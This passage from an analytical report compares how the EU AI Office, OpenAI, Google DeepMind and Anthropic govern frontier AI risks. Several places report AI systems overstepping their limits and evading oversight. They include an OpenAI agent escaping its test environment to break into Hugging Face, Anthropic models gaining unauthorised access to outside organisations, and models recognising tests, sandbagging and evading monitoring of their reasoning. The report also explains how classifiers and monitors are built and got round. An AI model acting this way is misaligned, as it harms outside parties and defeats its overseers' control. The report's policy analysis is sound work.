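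If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Meanwhile, its model can stay on the market even though the comparison that justified the exemption is no longer valid. The provider must still keep risks acceptable, so it couldn't wait six months to act if it learned of a serious danger.

### Four roles inside the company

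The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A provider can arrange them to suit its organisation, but it is presumed to comply if it uses the following structure:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, manage it. They pass narrower responsibilities to managers below them.
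- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks the process. This person can't also run research, product development or other business that may produce the risk.
- **Assurance:** a chief audit executive or similar figure tells the board whether the process is adequate, with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

This is close to the SaferAI proposal, in which the chief risk officer also challenges decisions without owning any risk. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

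The main difference is that SaferAI's register names an owner for every risk, while the Code's suggested structure divides ownership by research area or product. A manipulation campaign can involve several products. For example, a foreign group might use a company's chatbot to write messages, its voice model to make calls and its API to run the accounts. The three product managers could each do their job and still leave nobody responsible for managing the risk from the whole campaign. A provider can avoid this by naming one executive for each specified risk, but the Code doesn't require it.

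### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with providers but could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require mitigations, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

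The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available when these aren't sufficient. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This resembles closing an entry in a hazard log, except that an outside authority decides.

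The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026). Such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

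Two incidents that summer had made the questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases.

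In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. If that account is correct, a provider that keeps records in several places may have plenty of documents and still be unable to show a regulator how it contained a particular model.

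Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office's requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Code has instructions on all three. On security, for example, it lists isolated test environments as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also helps the Commission and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and the difficulty of monitoring models. In November the AI Office sought expert advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

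The Code's signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to make them apply the Code consistently. Consistency would help with forecasts, for example. Each provider must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and the Code allows it to draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. Joint forecasts are useful only if the tiers are comparable. If one company tests persuasion with a ten-minute conversation and another with a questionnaire about written arguments, a forecast that both will reach "tier 2" next year means little.

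### Complaints about scope and burden

The most direct criticism of the scope comes from the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code. They wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on publication. The computing threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then, and their providers would still have to follow a process designed for the most dangerous systems.

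The drafters want the Commission to raise or replace the threshold rather than weaken the Code. They also want the Commission to take capabilities into account and give providers a quick way to argue that a model above the threshold doesn't present systemic risk. This seems right because, although training computation is easy to measure before release, a model that needed an exceptional amount in 2024 may be ordinary a few years later.

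The work is considerable even for a company clearly within the Code's scope. If one team spent 20 business days on each of the four specified risks, testing alone would take 16 weeks. Large providers can run the tests in parallel, but a small one may not have four teams. The drafters acknowledge that risk management requires "significant investment of time and resources", and the Code reduces the burden in several ways. Providers don't have to repeat assessments that are still valid, and they can share evaluation methods. Smaller companies can put less detail in their Model Reports and seek help from the AI Office. Any provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

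Other critics worry that the rules cover too little. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act has a research exemption. The code's signatories have agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the Commission may have the least power over models before release, when providers are still learning what their models can do.

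Enforcement also depends on staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and to act before a major incident. The safety team would have two or three people per model if it supervised 15 models, but only one person for about every five models if it supervised 200. Staff have to check the evaluation results, samples and justification in every full Model Report.

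## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide which risks to track

The AI Office can read a provider's full reports, but the public sees much less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Neither company has published an internal risk register, so outsiders don't know whether one exists or what it might contain beyond these lists.

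### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts model abilities into two lists. OpenAI measures the "Tracked Categories" for every major release and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. The "Research Categories" could contribute to severe harm but don't qualify for tracking. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

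OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible risk scenario ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
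5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The date in the fourth criterion is useful because if OpenAI compared each model only with last year's tools, every model might seem to add very little, even if the series had advanced a lot since 2021.

OpenAI currently tracks three categories, each with two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
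|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
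| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and security controls while it develops one. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In all three categories, OpenAI says it will halt further development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

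OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow up with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. This report is much closer to a hazard log than the list of categories. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

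OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. But a risk register entry with adequate mitigations could later have weaker ones even if OpenAI's model hasn't changed.

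### The research list

The second list has five categories:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown.
- **Undermining safeguards:** for example, deceiving overseers or hiding flaws in safety code.
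- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat.

For these, OpenAI promises to develop risk scenarios, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". That goes further than NIST's request to "consider" tracking such risks, but falls far short of a promise to hold back a model.

OpenAI gives a "potential response" for each research category, and two of these add requirements once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI would then require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The argument for the safeguards would also have to hold up despite any ability or tendency to undermine them that testers had found in the model.

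In April 2025 these conditions were mostly hypothetical, because OpenAI believed its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. By November 2026 it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The conditions therefore now apply to its leading models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also has a section on undermining safeguards, so the company does publish work on the research list.

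*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism is that OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Another concern is that only the cybersecurity category directly triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI links the two because a model that can break through sandboxes and monitoring could stop the company from tracking any other risk. But a model could sabotage research its developers asked it to do without being good at hacking.

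### How categories move

OpenAI reviews the tracked list periodically, and whenever it learns something significant. The 2025 revision shows three kinds of move.

OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as one category but later split it. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list because it has its own tests and could lead to a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because their risk scenarios were not mature enough.

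OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks down to its research list. It gives several reasons, including that fissile material is hard to get and that much of the necessary expertise is classified. Scarce material makes an attack less likely, whereas classification mainly makes it harder for OpenAI to find out how much its model would help an attacker. OpenAI doesn't indicate how much each reason counted, so a reader can't tell whether it thinks the risk is low or just can't study it properly.

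Persuasion is no longer on either list. OpenAI (2025) still listed it as a framework category in a February update for the Paris AI summit, but the company removed it two months later. OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria. The company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

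OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but its removal is defensible on a strict reading of the criteria. Severity is a more likely reason than measurability, because researchers can test whether a conversation with a model changes people's minds. A campaign that swings an election could do great damage, but it would be hard to trace a path from there to thousands of deaths. Journalists and rival campaigns may also have time to expose it, so the harm isn't clearly instantaneous or irremediable.

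Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the argument because the need for a response from society doesn't remove OpenAI's own responsibility. Mowshowitz points to the Critical threshold in the first version of the framework, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. Such a model could presumably talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, or its overseers into switching off a safeguard, and either would pass any reasonable test of severity.

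The disagreement comes partly from looking at different models. OpenAI's explanation mentions influence operations and political content, which are problems with existing models, but its other categories also cover abilities that no model had in 2025. If OpenAI had judged persuasion in the same way, it would have fit naturally on the research list, which is for abilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

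In hazard-log terms, OpenAI transferred the persuasion entry rather than closing it. Other teams still work on persuasion, and OpenAI recorded its reasons for the change. But persuasion no longer has a threshold or a test whose result could delay a release.

### Manipulation returns through the law

A year later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. The document explains how OpenAI meets California's frontier AI law. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the EU Code, which obliges signatories to assess harmful manipulation. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own policy, which can go beyond the law, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal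 duties.

The two documents set very different thresholds for severity. The Governance Framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A poison attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet that definition, but it would not count as severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

The Governance Framework covers the same four risks that the Code specifies. It has three tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats, and the upper two closely match the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. It also has three tiers for loss of control, which include the ability to evade monitoring, but OpenAI considers most of this scale exploratory. The Preparedness Framework lists the same ability under a research category.

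The Code requires tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI's Governance Framework has a heading for manipulation with no tiers described under it. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing a method for manipulation. It thinks monitoring for this risk after release may be more useful than testing beforehand. The Governance Framework is only a summary, so the version OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain more.

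### A framework under revision

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

By August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it would "evolve" the framework because the company needed a broader approach. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and tightened security around its research.

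OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then applied the existing framework's two conditions for Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses the same three tracked categories. OpenAI clearly took the rating seriously, but version 2 of the framework requires it to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard, and contains no such standard. Outsiders can read about the new safeguards but can't use the framework to judge whether they are sufficient.

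### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its list around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which, without mitigations, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company uses early-warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching one.

Suppose that a CCL corresponds to solving 8 of 10 difficult tasks, and DeepMind sets the alarm at 5 (both numbers are invented). If a model scores 5, the company has time to prepare. But if one model scores 4 and the next scores 8, the alarm gives no advance warning. The right margin between the alarm and the CCL depends on how much models improve between tests and how dangerous the CCL is.

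Google DeepMind (2025) supplements these tests with a broader assessment that includes a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. That decision is the step most like a risk owner's sign-off.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, currently at version 3.1, divides risks into two groups. The first is misuse, which covers CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. The second combines misalignment with machine learning research and development, where the concern is a model that can do AI research.

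In April 2026 DeepMind also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation process once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a CCL. They are easy to confuse with OpenAI's tracked categories, which get OpenAI's strictest treatment.

DeepMind has changed its approach to misalignment more than once. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, dealt with "deceptive alignment" and ways to detect it, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The September 2025 version drew attention to models that might resist shutdown. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which broadly means a model's ability to avoid detection and understand its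 own circumstances, such as being in a test. The critical levels in that part of the framework are for AI research.

This makes misalignment easier to test. An evaluator can give a model a forbidden task and see whether it gets past a monitor, but no reliable test shows what the model would choose to do when nobody is watching. However, a model with harmful aims and a model with none could get the same result on the monitor test. The level can show when misalignment would be hard to catch, but someone still has to look for evidence that the model is misaligned.

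### Manipulation in both schemes

DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants.

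| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the list | Absent from the Preparedness Framework since April 2025; a systemic risk in the Governance Framework since May 2026 | A misuse risk with its own capability level since September 2025 |
| Threshold | No published tier | Systematic and substantial change in high-stakes contexts |
| Main evidence | Monitoring and misuse investigations after release | Evaluations, including some with human participants |
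| Can a test result alone trigger stronger duties? | Not under the Preparedness Framework | Yes, if the model reaches the level |

The invented model from the election example changed the voting intentions of 3 people in 100. DeepMind would have to decide whether that counts as "substantial", and it would have a lot of discretion because the definition gives no number. At OpenAI, the same result would not cross any published threshold. If a foreign group later used the model to contact voters, OpenAI's investigators might find the group's accounts and close them.

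OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relying on monitoring, because the damage also depends on how many voters the group reaches, which a trial before release can't measure. But monitoring can only find a campaign that has already started, which is too late to inform the decision to release the model. An entry for manipulation should include both kinds of evidence. The company could use the trial to decide how closely to monitor, and the monitoring to check its assumptions about reach.

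### Should a risk have to be measurable?

OpenAI's second criterion makes practical sense. A threshold commits the company to act when a test gives a certain result. If OpenAI promised to hold back any model that was "too good at undermining safeguards" but could not measure this, nobody could tell whether it had broken the promise. A list full of such promises would also distract the company from risks it can already address.

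The drawback is that the least understood risks get the weakest duties. OpenAI can judge a danger plausible and potentially catastrophic but still leave it on the research list because no adequate test exists. This would make safety engineers uneasy. The Ministry of Defence's rule is to assume the worst when information is missing, whereas missing information can lower a risk's status under OpenAI's criteria.

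Whether a risk is "measurable" is also a matter of degree. The tests are supposed to track the potential for harm closely, but the experts in SaferAI's workshop couldn't agree on whether hacking puzzles reveal much about real malware, so cybersecurity might not qualify on a strict reading. A category can also become harder to measure over time. In the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If that continues, the results for every tracked category will become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

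OpenAI already has a better rule for handling uncertainty within a risk category than for deciding which categories to track. If it can't overcome sandbagging, it can use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It could treat whole categories similarly, giving a plausible and severe risk a provisional level, with real duties, until better evidence justified a lower one. Doing this for every imaginable danger would halt development, so OpenAI would still need its other criteria to keep the list short.

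The duties could also depend on something other than a test score, such as the access a developer gives a model. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this would help. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The new rule still relies on a rough ranking of models, but nobody has to show that a particular model could escape before monitoring starts.

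## Anthropic's record of chemical and biological weapons risk

Outsiders can use several documents to trace what Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done about the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A list of tracked categories doesn't show this kind of follow-up. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against this risk, redefined its threshold for the most dangerous weapons, and corrected a rating it had already published.

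### What a Risk Report contains

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models at once, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, each report must include:

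- the catastrophic risks Anthropic assesses, and how it chose them
- evaluations and other evidence for every model covered
- the mitigations in place, and how effective they are
- the residual risk for each threat
- an overall assessment, and whether the benefits justify the risks
- noteworthy changes since the last report, including temporary lapses in the safeguards

Most of this would fit in a hazard log. The last item is unusual for a public document because it requires Anthropic to report its own failures.

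Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, and each describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it. They are the closest to risk owners, but they approve the report as a whole rather than individual risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, normally see the report after approval. They must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic's models adding little "marginal" risk to the risk from other developers' models.

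External review is compulsory only when a covered model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but did not do so for the August report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. That review did not cover weapons.

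### Thresholds without fixed safeguards

Under version 2 of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The policy required safeguards for each capability threshold and grouped them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed the weapons threshold before the level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) were ready, Anthropic had to delay the model, whatever other companies were doing.

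Version 3 replaced this with a table that lists Anthropic's own plans for each threshold in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

Little changed for weapons that already exist, and Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from its recommendation for the industry. It plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Its industry recommendation would probably require level 4 on RAND's security scale, so that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to obtain a model without safeguards. ASL-3 isn't designed to provide that level of security. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers are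 outside the threats it is meant to stop.

Anthropic's defence, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue.

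In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version of the policy mixes aspirational goals with soft commitments and contains no hard ones. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does say it will delay development or deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But Anthropic itself decides whether a competitor is close. The older rule was also easier for outsiders to check, because they could ask whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were in place, whereas now they have to judge the quality of an argument.

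### May 2025: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. That uncertainty was enough under its policy, which since October 2024 had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. This requirement resembles the Ministry of Defence's worst-case rule.

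Anthropic's concern at the time was that many people would use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a single method of bypassing the safeguards for a wide range of requests, than through theft of the model. It therefore narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that same month so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

The safeguards followed a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still has on its page of policy updates. It has four layers:

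1. Access controls decide who gets the standard safeguards and who, after vetting, gets looser ones.
2. Real-time classifiers, which are separate AI models, check what users ask and what Claude answers, and can block an answer as Claude writes it.
3. Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards in more depth.
4. A rapid-response team patches new jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers on them.

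Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The entry then contained two separate claims, that Anthropic could not rule out the model helping someone develop weapons and that the safeguards were adequate if it did.

### February 2026: two weapons entries

By February 2026, Anthropic had split the risk in two. The summary in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has most of the fields of a register entry:

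| | Existing weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to gain access to a weapon | Moderately resourced groups, perhaps with expert help, create a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Sonnet 4, which has only the weaker ASL-2 protections | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation results | Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge; Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker | Opus 4.6 can't yet help well-resourced groups do this, or help novices enough |
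| Safeguards | For Opus 4.6: classifiers, bug bounties, jailbreak fixes, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft | Continued monitoring of capabilities |
| Rating | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the entry for existing weapons, Anthropic accepts that its best model may be able to help and relies on safeguards to prevent this. In the entry for novel weapons, it argues that the model isn't capable enough to help. So a failed classifier would undermine the first rating, and a surprisingly good result in a biology test would undermine the second.

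The summary describes these results in words, without scores, so a reader can't tell from "high levels of knowledge" how much further the model would have to improve before the rating changed.

### A new threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team, while the new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To reach the new threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, so gradual progress since then still counts toward the threshold.

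The new threshold requires greater capability than the old one, but less potential harm. The old threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one requires potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The change in capability probably matters more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant groups, but judged them below the new threshold. Under the February wording, that possibility might have been enough to put them over the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also expects AI companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they think is harmless, which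 defeats the purpose of agreeing on it beforehand.

Anthropic released its next leading model in two forms, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for the public. Its system card for the release treats the model as capable of helping with existing weapons but not as crossing the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company still chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This restriction must also have blocked many harmless questions.

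### August 2026: the numbers behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the new threshold among the changes since February. It also contains more figures. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates for a novel-weapons catastrophe, which requires three steps:

- A given group makes a serious attempt: 1% to 10%.
- The attempt produces a weapon much worse than COVID-19: 1% to 10%.
- Someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident: 5% to 20% per decade.

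Multiplying the low ends gives a 1 in 200,000 chance for one group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. The top of that range is about 0.2% per year.

Mowshowitz thinks these figures are too low, especially the chance of release, given the history of accidents. He also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps. It should, and model evaluations inform this part of the calculation. If a model doubled each group's chance of success, it would double the total risk even if it did not change who tried or who released the weapon.

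The word "low" conveys little without a severity rating, because a low probability can still mean a large expected loss. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of another COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times worse, so a 0.2% chance would carry about twice that expected damage. This estimate seems to cover the danger as a whole, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns the risk from its own models.

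Anthropic's evidence about capability comes from realistic biology tasks, uplift trials, comparisons with experts, and experts' impressions. It cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Mowshowitz isn't worried by a speed-up of that size, but would be worried by a model that lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. An average can hide this difference. In a hypothetical example, 12 people in 100 complete a task unaided and 17 complete it with a model. The uplift is 1.42 times, and it includes five people who would otherwise have failed.

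Anthropic also argues that serious help requires sustained contact with a model, partly because the models' strategic judgment is poor. Mowshowitz replies that a group might be missing only one piece of knowledge, which it could get in a single conversation. Both could be right about different groups, so a test of whole projects and a test of single obstacles would each cover cases the other misses.

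An attacker might hijack an AI agent that is exempt from the classifiers by planting instructions in something it reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a weapon this way. It bases this on criminals' behavior rather than on tests of the model. If hijacking were easy, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and no such operation seems to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against a large, reliable operation, but weaker evidence against a group that needs to succeed only a few times.

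The August risk rating for novel chemical and biological weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty. The rating for existing weapons was also "low", one step worse than the rating published in February.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The worse rating came from a gap in access control. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and judge the answers to provide training data. The biological classifiers didn't block anything on the platforms these workers used from May 2025, when the ASL-3 protections began, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

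The cause was a setting meant for Anthropic's internal use, which switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the workers, and many had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that such an attacker could probably have been hired before April 2026.

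In 2025, Anthropic worried that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model, mainly as a result of jailbreaks or theft. The gap created the same situation without a jailbreak or theft.

From April 2026 the classifiers covered this traffic too, which closed the gap for new conversations. For the old ones, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

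| Source of flagged conversations | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

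That is probably right, but the review has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have been a good way in for an attacker, yet staff read only a sample of the conversations from that group. If 10 of the 378 conversations had been malicious (the 10 is an invented figure), a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 43% of the time. Second, conversation length is a poor guide to how much help someone got in total. The average worker had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, enough to spread a long project over many short conversations.

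According to rud.is, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days on the grounds that work towards a biological weapon may look harmless in any single request and become visible only across many. A search for suspicious individual conversations could therefore miss it.

After the discovery, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from existing weapons from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. The rating stayed at "low" after the gap was closed because, Anthropic says, finding one such problem makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. This reasoning is sound and would be familiar to safety engineers, since a failure that lasts eleven months is also evidence about how well the company checks its controls.

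A second incident on the same platforms ended faster. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it learned of it through an outside tip, so the quick response is little evidence of how well it detects such incidents.

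### How much three layers let through

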